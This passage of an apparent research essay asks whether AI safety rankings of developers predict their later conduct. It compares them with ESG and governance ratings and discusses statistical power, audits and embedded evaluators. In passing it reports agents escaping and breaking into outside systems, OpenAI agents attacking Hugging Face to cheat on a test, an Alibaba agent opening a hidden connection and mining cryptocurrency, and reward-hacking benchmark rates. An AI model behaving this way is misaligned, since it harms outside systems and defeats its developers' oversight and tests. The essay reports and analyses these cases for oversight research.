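Serafeim and Yoon (2022) got a more favourable result in *Stock price reactions to ESG news*, when they tested whether ESG ratings predicted later news about a company. Kellogg Insight's *How Useful Are ESG Ratings for Sustainable Investors?* (2021) describes their method. They averaged the scores of three raters (MSCI, Sustainalytics and Thomson Reuters) and compared the average with 31,854 observations of ESG news from January 2010 to June 2018. Software had rated each item from negative to positive. For example, a factory accident that injured workers would count as bad news, and a new environmental initiative as good news.

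Companies with higher average ratings later had more positive news. When Serafeim and Yoon sorted companies into ten groups by rating, the news became steadily better from the lowest group to the highest. The ratings predicted news less well when the three raters strongly disagreed about a company.

MSCI's ratings predicted the news best of the three, so Serafeim and Yoon tested a hypothetical portfolio that bought companies MSCI rated much higher than the other two raters did and sold companies it rated much lower. The portfolio beat the market by 4.27 percent a year, which suggests that MSCI's ratings contained information that share prices did not yet reflect. If they used the same years to identify the best rater and to test the portfolio, that figure overstates the return an investor could have expected.

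News coverage is a less direct measure of conduct than a fine or a spill. A company can get good coverage through publicity without behaving better, and raters also read the news, so the ratings may predict later coverage partly because reputations persist. When Serafeim and Yoon controlled for how much ESG information a company published, the relationship between ratings and later news stayed about the same, although in a much smaller sample. This makes it unlikely that the ratings predicted news only because companies that disclose more get better coverage.

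The most plausible way to reconcile this finding with the one on penalties is that ESG ratings contain information about a company's reputation but much less about whether it obeys the law. A similar rating of AI developers could help a customer who worries about embarrassing headlines, but it would be much less useful to an official deciding which developers to inspect.

### Four ratings of corporate governance

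Corporate governance is the set of rules and people that control a company, such as its board, auditors and shareholder votes. Several firms began selling governance ratings around the time of the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Unlike the AI raters, they claimed to make forecasts. One advertised that, before Enron and WorldCom collapsed, it had identified their boards as likely to run into trouble.

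*Rating the Ratings* (Daines, Gow and Larcker, 2008) tested whether four company ratings, as they stood on 31 December 2005, predicted later outcomes. The outcomes were earnings restatements (corrections to accounts already published), class-action lawsuits and three measures of financial performance. Restatements affected about 6 percent of the companies, and about 3.5 percent faced a class action in the following two years. Daines and colleagues ran each test with and without controls for factors such as company size and debt.

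| Rating | Companies rated | What the rater relied on | Predicted restatements? | Predicted lawsuits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGR (Audit Integrity) | 6,714 | Statistical analysis, mainly of financial statements | Yes, weakly | Yes, weakly |
| GMI (GovernanceMetrics International) | 1,565 | Hundreds of yes-or-no items on governance and compliance | Yes, weakly | Only with controls |
| TCL (The Corporate Library) | 1,906 | Analysts' judgement, given as a letter from A to F | No, although its accounting component did | Only without controls |
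| CGQ (Institutional Shareholder Services) | 5,059 | More than 60 weighted items from filings and company surveys | No | No; higher-rated companies had more lawsuits, but only without controls |

"Weakly" means the relationship was statistically detectable but of little practical use. Daines and colleagues show this with GMI, the rating that best predicted restatements. Of 1,489 companies, 108 later restated their earnings. A model based only on financial data flagged 98 companies, of which 11 restated. With GMI added, the model flagged 240 companies, of which 28 restated. It caught more than twice as many restatements, but about one in nine flagged companies restated in either case, and overall accuracy fell from 88 to 80 percent. Predicting that no company would restate would have been right about 93 percent of the time.

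Adding AGR to a model that predicts lawsuits caught nine more companies that were later sued, but it also produced 28 more false alarms. This is worthwhile only for someone who considers a missed lawsuit more than three times as bad as a false alarm. An official with few inspectors might decide against using AGR, while an investor who can easily buy other shares might use it. Daines and colleagues add that they fitted and tested the models on the same companies, so AGR would probably do worse on new ones.

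AGR had the best record overall. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *How Good Are Commercial Corporate Governance Ratings?* reports that it had weak but significant correlations with four of the five outcomes, while CGQ, the most prominent rating, had none. According to Kellogg Insight's *Rating the Raters of Corporate Governance*, the other three raters compared companies with "best practices", such as having mostly independent directors. AGR worked mainly from financial statements, which listed companies must publish and outside auditors check. This resembles the difference between KLD's strengths and concerns, but less closely, because GMI was a best-practice rating and still had some success.

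In the version of the study that the Journal of Financial Economics published in 2010, Daines and colleagues conclude that the commercial rankings do not give shareholders useful information.

### Agreement and stability among the governance raters

The four raters' ratings were almost unrelated, though they should have agreed if all four had measured the same quality well. Five of the six pairs had correlations between about 0 and 0.08. Only GMI and CGQ agreed moderately, at 0.48, probably because they used some of the same information. Their agreement gave investors little evidence about whether either was right, since GMI had some success at predicting restatements and CGQ had essentially none.

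Serafeim and Yoon found the opposite, that ratings predicted better where raters agreed. The difference may lie in how the raters came to agree. Agreement makes ratings more credible when raters reach it from separate evidence, but raters who score the same checklist can agree and all be wrong.

Some ratings also changed for reasons that had little to do with the companies. A company's defences against a hostile takeover rarely change, and TCL's score for them had a year-to-year correlation of 0.94, but the equivalent CGQ score had a correlation of 0.25. Daines and colleagues suspect that Institutional Shareholder Services had changed its formula, possibly to keep the score in line with companies' past performance. The Future of Life Institute made a smaller change to its own method when it revised the indicators in its AI Safety Index between early editions.

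Ratings that predict poorly could still influence companies. In a 2007 survey, directors of public companies ranked Institutional Shareholder Services third among the groups that most influenced their boards, behind institutional investors and analysts. Daines and colleagues found almost no evidence that the firm used its own ratings when it advised shareholders how to vote, so a company that changed its board to improve its rating may have gained little else.

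### Credit ratings and outcomes that anyone can count

Aaron Yoon told Kellogg Insight that nobody had really assessed ESG ratings because "there hasn't been a clear outcome variable". He contrasted them with bond ratings, which estimate how likely a borrower is to repay and can be checked against later defaults. Defaults are usually a matter of record, so raters and their critics don't have to decide afterwards what counts as a failure.

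Credit ratings are simple to test. A researcher groups borrowers by grade, waits several years and counts the defaults in each group. If the ratings work, the share of defaults should rise with each step down the scale. Researchers have run such tests on Moody's and Standard & Poor's ratings of companies, and have also compared ratings of governments with debt and currency crises. Chatterji and colleagues saw their study as the environmental counterpart of that work.

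Governance ratings were tested against a less clear-cut outcome, accounting restatements. Daines and colleagues point out that a restatement requires a minimum of good governance, because someone has to discover the error first. A company with very weak controls might publish false accounts for years and look better in the data than one that catches and corrects a mistake.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI developers

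The ratings that predicted later conduct relied more on what companies had already done, or on figures that an outsider had checked, than on good practices. The clearest tests also used outcomes that the rater could not define in its own favor. Agreement among raters improved prediction in one study but not in another. These conditions hold only in part for AI developers.

The AI Safety Index gives very little weight to past conduct such as major incidents, whereas half of KLD's 14 environmental questions were about problems. Most of the rest of an Index grade depends on policies, tests, research and disclosure, which are more like the items KLD counted as strengths than those it counted as concerns. SaferAI scores only frameworks, not conduct.

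But an AI developer's past may not predict its future as well as a chemical company's does. A factory that pollutes this year will usually still be there next year, with the same equipment and many of the same managers. An AI company replaces its main product every few months, and the new one may be able to do things the old one could not. Before 2026, a clean record on escaped agents might have meant only that a company's agents weren't yet good enough to escape. If past conduct is a weaker guide for AI developers, the reasoning of Chatterji and colleagues implies that raters should put more weight on current management, provided they can judge it reliably. KLD's record with strengths suggests that this is difficult.

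Some of this conduct recurred and some did not. Google released a major model without a timely card at least three times between early 2025 and early 2026. Another OpenAI agent escaped in September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face. But xAI, which missed its deadlines in 2025, then published its framework updates on schedule. It seems easy for a company to start meeting deadlines once a law requires the document, while problems with containing agents may last as long as a company runs them in large numbers.

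Anyone can check whether an AI developer published a system card by the day it released a model, although the rate of lapses depends on which releases count as major. Serious incidents are far harder to count, because developers don't share a definition of them or report them all publicly. Like financial restatements, they also enter the data only if someone notices them.

A simple count of incidents would also have the weakness that Chatterji and colleagues found in KLD's ratings, which identified the biggest polluters better than the companies that polluted most for their size. Adjusting for size in AI would mean measuring incidents per thousand agent runs, but nobody outside the companies knows the number of runs.

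Reliable outside figures on AI companies are also scarce. The environmental studies could use the chemical releases that companies must report to a government agency, and AGR could draw on audited accounts. Even where SB 53 requires AI companies to publish reports, the companies write up their own test results, and no auditor has to check them yet.

AI raters have tried to make up for this by asking companies directly. Institutional Shareholder Services also surveyed companies, and its rating predicted nothing. The rating had other weaknesses, so the surveys may not be to blame, but a questionnaire completed by the company is a poor substitute for inspecting it from the inside. Asking employees is more promising because they can contradict management, but Chatterji and colleagues cite research showing that workers at the same company often disagree about which personnel practices it has.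 Unions and managers even disagree about how often they meet. A rater would need answers from many employees, not just one whistleblower or compliance officer, before treating them as a measurement.

SaferAI, the Index and the 2023 review by Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues all put Anthropic first, but their agreement looks more like that between GMI and CGQ than independent confirmation, because they rely on much the same published material. Agreement with a rater who used different evidence, such as incident logs or staff interviews, would be a better reason to trust the ranking.

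## What the cases show together, and why so few firms cannot settle the question

Chatterji and colleagues could check KLD's ratings against the pollution records of 588 companies over 13 years. The AI Safety Index covers nine companies, and its first edition came out only two years ago. The table compares earlier grades with later conduct in six cases.

| Case | Earlier grade | Later conduct | Was the grade a good guide? | Main rival explanation |
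|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | October 2023: Anthropic B; Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI C; Amazon E; Meta F | Amazon and Meta scored lowest of the six again in 2024; OpenAI's safety team got far less computing power than announced | Yes for the bottom two, no for the order of the other four | Both sets of scores reward publishing documents |
| System cards and safeguards | December 2024: Anthropic C; Google DeepMind and OpenAI D+; Meta F | At least three of Google's seven major releases and one of OpenAI's five had no timely card; Anthropic and Meta had no known lapse | Yes for Anthropic, no for Meta | Evidence on Anthropic and Meta is thin |
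| xAI | D- in December 2024, D in both 2025 editions | Missed deadlines, a broken honesty rule and the image scandal | Yes for the letter, no for its rank of fourth | Most companies outside the top three had similar grades |
| Pause commitments | OpenAI D+ in December 2024, Anthropic C+ in December 2025 | Both weakened their commitments, as did Google DeepMind and Meta | No | Every company faced the same competition |
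| Agent break-ins | July 2026: Anthropic C+, OpenAI C, Meta D+ | All three disclosed that agents had broken into outside systems | No | Stronger models and more agents |
| Meta | F in December 2024 | Better documents and testing, but a weaker pause commitment and an agent break-in | No for documents, yes for the rest | New laws and deadlines, and perhaps the F itself |

The grades were most useful for predicting whether developers would publish safety documents. Anthropic had the best grade in December 2024 and no known lapse with its system cards afterwards, while Google, OpenAI and xAI had lower grades and each released a major model without a card. Meta did not fit this pattern. Publishing documents is also the conduct closest to what raters grade.

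The grades did not predict which companies would keep their pause commitments, because all four that had made one weakened it. How well the grades predicted serious incidents depends on the type of incident. xAI's image scandal followed a low grade, but the agent break-ins happened at the companies ranked first, second and fourth. There are too few clearly broken commitments to show a pattern.

These cases may make the grades look less predictive than they are. Episodes attract attention when something goes wrong or changes, but a low-graded company that carries on as before makes no news. Z.ai got an F in July 2025 after signing the Seoul pledge without publishing a framework, and a year later it still had none. The F was a good forecast, but a reader could have made the same one by assuming that Z.ai would not change.

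### The closest thing to a published test

As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have compared an AI safety ranking with what the companies did afterwards. In their survey of earlier work, Wang and colleagues list eight scored assessments of AI developers but mention no such test. They do cite Kogen's 2024 study of the Ranking Digital Rights ranking, which has scored technology and telecommunications companies since 2015 on how well they respect users' rights. Kogen read the organisation's internal documents, interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and found that the ranking gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information. This finding does not show that a company's score predicted its behaviour.

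Stelling and colleagues say that published documents alone cannot show whether companies put their commitments into practice. They add that a company with fewer public commitments "may nonetheless have stronger internal processes".

The Future of Life Institute has come close to making a forecast once, in its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). The report noted a large gap between the top three companies and the other five, and suggested that recent steps by some of the five could help close it in the next edition, such as Meta's new safety framework and a plan for existential risks that Z.ai said it was developing. Meta's score did rise in July 2026, but the other four companies' scores fell, including Z.ai's, and the gap between the two groups' average scores grew from 1.28 points to 1.48. The institute had only said that the gap might narrow, and a later grade is not the same as later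 conduct. Still, its staff knew these companies well and misjudged the direction in which most of them were heading.

### How strong a match nine companies would need

Researchers usually take a rank correlation seriously if chance alone would produce one at least that strong, in either direction, less than 5 percent of the time. With few companies, a safety ranking must match later conduct almost perfectly to pass this test.

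Six companies can finish in 720 orders. One matches the ranking under test exactly, five differ from it by one swap between neighbours, and six differ by two separate swaps. These 12 orders all have a correlation of at least 0.89 with the ranking. They make up 1.7 percent of the total, or 3.3 percent after adding the 12 that are equally close to the reverse order. The next highest possible correlation is 0.83, which chance would match or exceed in either direction 5.8 percent of the time, so it misses the usual 5 percent threshold.

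Standard statistical tables give the following thresholds, assuming no ties:

| Number of companies | Example | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | The 2023 review; the Index in December 2024 | 0.89 |
| 7 | The Index in July 2025 | 0.79 |
| 8 | The Index in December 2025 | 0.74 |
| 9 | The Index in July 2026 | 0.70 |
| 16 | Companies that signed the White House commitments | 0.50 |
| 30 | More than any of the four raters has graded | 0.36 |

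The scores that Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues gave six companies in 2023 have a correlation of 0.62 with the 2024 scores, well below 0.89. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about -0.4 to 0.95, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate negative relationship between the two years' rankings to an almost perfect positive one.

Failing to detect a correlation would not show that the grades are useless either. If the true correlation between grades and later conduct were 0.5, strong enough to help a customer choose a supplier, a study of nine companies would detect it only about one time in four. A study would need about 30 companies to detect it four times in five.

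The only large, stable gap in the Index separates the top three companies from the rest, so a simpler test could check whether those three behave better than the other six. Suppose six of the nine companies skip a system card, and they are exactly the six with lower grades. Chance would produce that result only once in 84 times, which would be strong evidence, but one exception in each group would leave almost none. If one of the top three skipped a card and one of the other six published on time, chance would produce a result at least as favorable to the rankings 19 times in 84, or 23 percent of the time.

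### Four editions are not four samples

The Index's four editions together contain 30 overall grades. If these were independent observations, a correlation as low as 0.36 would be statistically significant.

But those grades belong to nine companies, and their order changes little from one edition to the next. Among the companies in both editions, the correlation between ranks is 0.77 for December 2024 and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), 0.96 for July and December 2025, and 0.79 for December 2025 and July 2026. If a company's grade and conduct never changed, grading it four times would provide no more information than grading it once. A correlation of 0.5 across the 30 grades would then look convincing, although with only nine companies it would need to be 0.70 to be convincing.

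Later editions do add information when a company's grade changes sharply, as xAI's did in July 2026. But such changes have been few, and some partly reflect new indicators or a company's decision not to answer the survey.

### Two incidents in ten releases

Incident counts are even harder to interpret, because some companies have more chances to fail than others. If a busy company has two incidents in ten releases and a smaller one has none in three, the smaller company looks safer. We can test this comparison by assuming that both have the same risk of an incident per release.

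Ten of the 13 releases belong to the busy company, so any given incident has a 10 in 13 chance of happening there. The chance that both incidents happen there is:

$$\frac{10}{13} \times \frac{10}{13} = \frac{100}{169} \approx 0.59$$

Two equally careful companies would therefore produce this apparently damning record 59 percent of the time. (If each release can have at most one incident, the figure is 10/13 × 9/12, or 58 percent.) The chance of such a one-sided result would fall below 5 percent only if the busy company had at least 12 incidents and the smaller one had none.

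The same data leave each company's true incident rate very uncertain. Two incidents in ten releases are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent, and no incidents in three releases with a rate from 0 to about 71 percent.

The system card records have this problem too. Google had no timely card for at least three of seven major releases, and OpenAI for one of five. If both companies had the same lapse rate, Google would still account for at least three of the four lapses 42 percent of the time. If the true rates were 43 and 20 percent, a study would need about 60 releases from each company to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Google made seven major releases in about two years, so reaching 60 at that pace would take about 17 years.

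Serious incidents are even rarer. A study would need about 70 incidents in total to show reliably that one company has twice the incident rate of another with equal exposure. The better-documented agent cases of 2026 number about a dozen across five developers. Incident records also cannot test the Existential Safety domain, a sixth of the overall grade, because the catastrophes it concerns have not happened.

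### Outsiders see only some incidents

Even a long list of incidents could mislead if it left out more of one company's failures than another's. Suppose a careful company has 10 incidents and reports 8 of them, while a careless one has 20 and reports 4. Counting public reports would make the careful company look twice as dangerous.

Detection can depend on luck as well as honesty. Alibaba's research paper on ROME, the agent behind the company's entry in the July 2026 Index, describes how the agent probed internal networks during training, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted chips to mine cryptocurrency. According to the evidence sheet in that edition, a firewall detected this before the research team did. With a weaker firewall, or without the paper, Alibaba Cloud's record would have looked better.

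Companies may share information about some incidents with competitors but not with the public. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an information-sharing agreement that covers exploitable flaws, unauthorized access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The institute found it unclear how companies were implementing and using the agreement.

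Public incident databases do not solve the problem. The 2026 AI Index, a separate annual report from Stanford University, counted 362 AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to the security blog RockCyber. The underlying database relies on media reports and covers many kinds of harm, from damaged reputations to safety failures. The count dipped in 2022 because of a problem with collecting reports, and the 55 percent rise in 2025 may also partly reflect more reporting.

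Classifying the incidents is another source of error. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared a language model's classifications with those of human reviewers on ten incident reports. Ten reports can reveal obvious faults in a method, but if the model had matched the reviewers on nine of them, its true rate of agreement could still be anywhere from about 56 percent to nearly 100 percent. The researchers intended the pilot as groundwork for a larger study.

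Giving outsiders better access to AI companies will create a new bias before it removes the old one. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #197* that OpenAI is allowing at least some form of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. They will probably find incidents that would otherwise go unnoticed. OpenAI's record could then get worse compared with that of a company that keeps evaluators out, even if OpenAI's safety improves.

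### Disputed breaches and outcomes with no clear date

Many outcomes also require a judgement about whether a company did anything wrong. For example, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have a defence for what they did in February 2026, within three months of the December 2025 grades. Anthropic replaced its pause commitment, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that critics thought its framework required, and Google updated Gemini 3 Deep Think without publishing new risk evaluations.

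Each of the three episodes can be judged a breach or not, which gives eight possible sets of verdicts. The December ranking put Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Google DeepMind third. Two of the eight sets would support that order, for example one in which only Google was in breach. Two would reverse it, two would leave the companies tied, and two would fit neither the order nor its reverse. Whether the ranking appears to have worked therefore depends partly on how one judges the three disputes.

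Disagreement like this weakens any correlation. A standard formula from psychological testing gives the size of the effect:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability of grades} \times \text{reliability of outcomes}}$$

Reliability measures how consistently a method gives the same result, on a scale from 0 to 1. The correlation of 0.79 between the last two editions is a rough estimate of the grades' reliability. If the reliability of judgments of later conduct were only 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 between grades and conduct would appear as about 0.5, well below the 0.70 needed with nine companies.

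Some outcomes are hard to date. According to the July 2026 evidence sheet, OpenAI employees reportedly flagged a user's conversations in 2025 as a sign of serious danger to others and recommended telling the Canadian police. OpenAI allegedly rejected the recommendation and only banned the account. Eight months later, in 2026, the user killed eight people at Tumbler Ridge. This outcome would test the December 2025 grade if dated by the attack, but an earlier grade if dated by OpenAI's decision. The decision is the better measure of the company's conduct, but the public did not know about it when the institute issued either grade.

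### Grades that already include past incidents

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute added an indicator for major safety incidents. Using past failures to predict future ones is sensible, but it makes the later grades harder to interpret. If a company with a bad record gets a low grade and then has another incident, readers cannot tell whether the reviewers' judgement of its policies helped predict the incident or whether the record alone would have been enough.

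An outsider could separate the two only by removing the indicator and recalculating the grade, which is impossible at present because reviewers choose their own weights and give one grade for the whole domain. Even before the new indicator was added, the grades partly reflected past conduct, because the institute's first edition in December 2024 already had an indicator for compliance with public commitments.

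The new indicator is also too broad to serve as a yes-or-no outcome, because the evidence sheet lists at least one incident for each of the nine companies. Some incidents involve harm that a company's product allegedly contributed to, such as the users' deaths that led to lawsuits. Others are attacks on the company, such as the theft of 450 repositories of code and training data from Mistral and the cyberattacks that led DeepSeek to limit new registrations. DeepSeek also left a database of more than a million records, including users' chats, open to anyone on the internet. A study that recorded only whether a company had an incident would find no difference between Anthropic and Mistral.

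### The limits the institute acknowledges

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 edition of the Index lists several limits that would weaken it as a forecast even if there were enough companies to test it. The Institute's researchers cannot independently verify what companies tell them and must assume that official reports are truthful. They often cannot distinguish a company that is bad at safety from one that is bad at explaining what it does. They also left out important practices because they had too little evidence about them, such as how much companies spend on protecting their model weights.

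The institute also warns that its focus on documents may undervalue "hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". In its survey answers, for example, OpenAI reported formal incident response plans with thresholds for escalating problems to more senior staff. Yet its staff did not act in time on warning signs that one team noticed in late May, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI may have described its plans accurately, but a survey can hardly measure whether staff habitually report strange observations and take them seriously.

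The institute says its Current Harms domain relies on benchmarks and documented incidents, and so probably understates harms such as psychological dependence on chatbots. It recommends treating benchmark results as a minimum standard. It also acknowledges that letting experts decide which indicators matter most makes it harder to grade consistently across reviewers and domains. That discretion probably adds noise to the scores.

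### What a fair test could look like

Researchers could run a better test without waiting 17 years, but they would have to plan it before the conduct happened. They would start with more companies. The Index, Wang and colleagues, and Stelling and colleagues have between them scored at least 22. One rater would have to score them all by the same method, and some might release too few models to be useful.

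If each of the 22 companies released three major models a year, the study would have 66 releases a year. After about two years, it could compare 60 releases from higher-graded companies with 60 from lower-graded ones. It would probably need somewhat longer, because releases by the same company resemble one another.

The researchers should publish their list of outcomes and their rules for judging them before they see any results, a practice known as pre-registration. Otherwise they can keep trying comparisons until one appears to show a link. The Index has an overall grade and six domain grades, and comparing each with four kinds of outcome gives 28 possible comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and the grades predicted nothing, there would be a 76 percent chance of at least one result that was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The real comparisons overlap, so the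 risk is smaller but still large.

Pre-registration would also require the researchers to define a major release and decide who judges disputes. Two readers could compare the old and new versions of a safety framework with the company's name removed and decide whether the new version is weaker. Some frameworks would still be easy to recognize, but removing the name would reduce the influence of the company's reputation.

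The outcomes should be common enough to count, such as system cards and perhaps repeated tests of how models behave. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker that the AI safety startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking (exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task). Across 25 scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did this 4.1 percent of the time and xAI's Grok 4.7 did it 50.9 percent of the time. A gap that wide would be very unlikely to arise by chance, even with one attempt per scenario.

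The tracker also shows why researchers have to choose the benchmark in advance. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had the seven best results for reward hacking, as the July 2026 grades would suggest, but Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8 percent, worse than xAI's. On prompt injection, where attackers hide instructions in the material a model reads, Google's Gemini 4 models were the best. The Index's third place for Google DeepMind therefore looks too generous for reward hacking and too harsh for prompt injection. Part of this may come from comparing a Flash model, built for speed and low cost, with other developers' flagships, so the study would also need a rule for choosing models.

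Benchmarks may miss the conduct that matters most. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest reward-hacking rate, at 0.8 percent, less than five months after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test. OpenAI may have fixed the problem, or the benchmark's scenarios may be too unlike the conditions that produced the attack. Benchmark results should therefore supplement the rate of real incidents.

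Finally, the grades should have to improve on forecasts made without them. Of Google's and OpenAI's counted major releases since November 2024, nine came after an earlier counted release and have a known card record. Predicting that each company would repeat what it did last time would have been right for five of the nine, and always predicting a timely card would have been right for seven. Both companies had a D+, so the grades gave no reason to expect them to behave differently and could not have improved on either forecast. A larger study could compare three forecasts of each company's lapse rate, based on the industry average, the company's own rate in the previous year, and that rate combined with its grade. The grade has predictive value of its own only if the combined forecast is more accurate for releases not used to build it.

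Published grades may also prompt companies to improve, which would hide how accurate the grades were. A rater could avoid this by choosing some newly added companies at random and keeping their grades secret for a year. Comparing their conduct with that of the new companies whose grades were published would show whether publicity changed conduct. The rater could also check the secret grades against what the companies did that year to see how well it had judged them.

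## What a ranking would have to measure to track real safety

Even a well-planned study would test grades based mostly on what companies publish. The earlier cases depended on six things that raters either could not see or gave little weight: what a company does when keeping a promise would hurt its business, how easily it can change its rules, how well it protects its model weights, what risks it takes with models before release, whether its staff can object, and how often its AI agents cause incidents relative to how much work they do. Outsiders can already measure how easily the rules change, but measuring the other five requires evidence from inside the company.

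### What the grades left out

Raters learn little about a company from a promise it could keep without sacrifice. A rater could list the occasions when a company's own rules required a delay, extra spending or withholding a model, and record what the company did each time. To check whether OpenAI gave its safety team the promised fifth of its computing power, a rater would need the team's requests for chips and the managers' replies. OpenAI has those records, but reporters had to rely on anonymous sources.

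Some of these occasions never become visible, because a company can avoid the burden by concluding that its model has not reached a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined one such judgement using a private version of the report and other unpublished data. METR agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

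A rater can measure how easily a company can change its rules by reading them and checking who must approve a change, whether anyone outside the company must consent, and how much notice the public gets. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy would score badly on notice, since it took effect the day it was published. The rater should also check whether the law applies to the document that contains the detailed promises, because Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document for legal purposes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is designed, in the company's words, to meet "the baseline legal requirements" of several AI laws.

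Rating the security of model weights needs a different approach, because a company has good reason to keep its defences secret. An outside team could try to steal the weights and publish only the result. RAND's report on protecting weights describes five security levels, based on how capable an attacker the defences could stop. Publishing a company's level would give customers useful information without helping thieves much. The rater could also report how many employees have standing access to the weights, since Anthropic's May 2025 revision stopped requiring protection against those employees.

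Raters have mostly judged a model's risks by the tests its developer ran before release. Apollo Research, a firm that tests whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which began much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model, for example on whether monitoring covers every use. A rater with access to internal logs could measure the share of agent runs that the company monitors, the time between a model's first internal use and its first risk assessment, and the time from a warning sign to a decision. OpenAI's detection time fell from 68 days to minutes between May and September 2026, so this measure can show a change that a company's grade misses.

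A ranking would also have to check a developer's rules on staff objections against what happens to people who object. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026), OpenAI promises to protect staff from retaliation if they raise concerns in good faith. In October the company fired three employees who worked on safety. It said they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed OpenAI had fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which the company disputed. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak.

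Outsiders can't yet tell which account is right, but a rater who read only the policy document would not have known there was a dispute. An anonymous survey of many employees, like the safety-climate surveys used in other industries, would be better evidence if an outsider ran it. The company could also disclose how many concerns staff raised, how long it took to answer them, and how many of the people who raised them still worked there a year later.

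Incident counts need a denominator, such as the number of agent runs, which only the developers know. California's figure of more than 80 cases at OpenAI doesn't have one. Suppose one company had 80 cases in 40 million agent runs, or 2 per million, and a smaller one had 5 in 500,000, or 10 per million. The company with more cases would be the safer one.

### How outsiders can get inside evidence

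Some of this evidence has reached the public through lawsuits and employees who talked to reporters. Both depend on something having gone wrong, and they cover some companies much better than others. A rater comparing nine developers needs access that doesn't depend on a scandal, through audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, or reports required by law.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed audit proposal. It proposes that independent experts use non-public information to check developers' safety and security claims, and compare each company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The auditors would cover misuse of models, unintended model behaviour, theft of weights or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally,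 with access to compute allocation, governance records and staff interviews. Such audits would cover most of what the grades left out.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | What the auditors rely on | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company, about particular systems | The best current practice; proposed as the baseline for all leading developers |
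| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements, covering the company more broadly | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, and a fuller range of systems and decisions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels measure how well the auditors know a company, not how safe it is, so a company could do badly in an AAL-2 audit. Separating the two would also be useful in a ranking. The AI Safety Index gives each domain one grade, whether the evidence is a company's unverified survey answer or an outside test. If the institute also published a level for each finding, readers could see how much of a C+ depends on the company's unverified claims. Most of the Index would probably fall below AAL-1, since its staff cannot verify what companies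 tell them.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, which might happen within days. But a grade in the Index stands until the next edition, five to seven months later, whatever the company releases or changes in the meantime.

The supply of auditors is a weak point in the proposal. Its co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and the nonprofit research lab Transluce, all of which stand to gain work from it, although being listed as an author does not imply endorsing every claim. These organisations are small, and Brundage and colleagues name growing the field quickly without losing quality as one of the main challenges.

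### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators go further than visiting auditors because they work inside a company alongside its staff. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring them in and let them publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI and promised "employee-like access".

The companies were less generous in private at first. Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (The Indian Express) that both were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks. They worried that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and one source said its talks with some evaluators had moved on by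 8 October.

A week later Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had started work. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it removed.

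Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR has the highest. The middle tier offers more information than the lowest and the right to publish without approval. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

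Anthropic's choice of Accenture, the consulting firm, as its first named embedded evaluator is harder to reconcile with its own standards. Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Accenture may do careful work, but a rater should give its approval less weight than METR's.

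### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with four organisations. One of them, Goodfire, specialises in analysing what happens inside models.

| Evaluator | What it will assess | A limit on the work |
|---|---|---|
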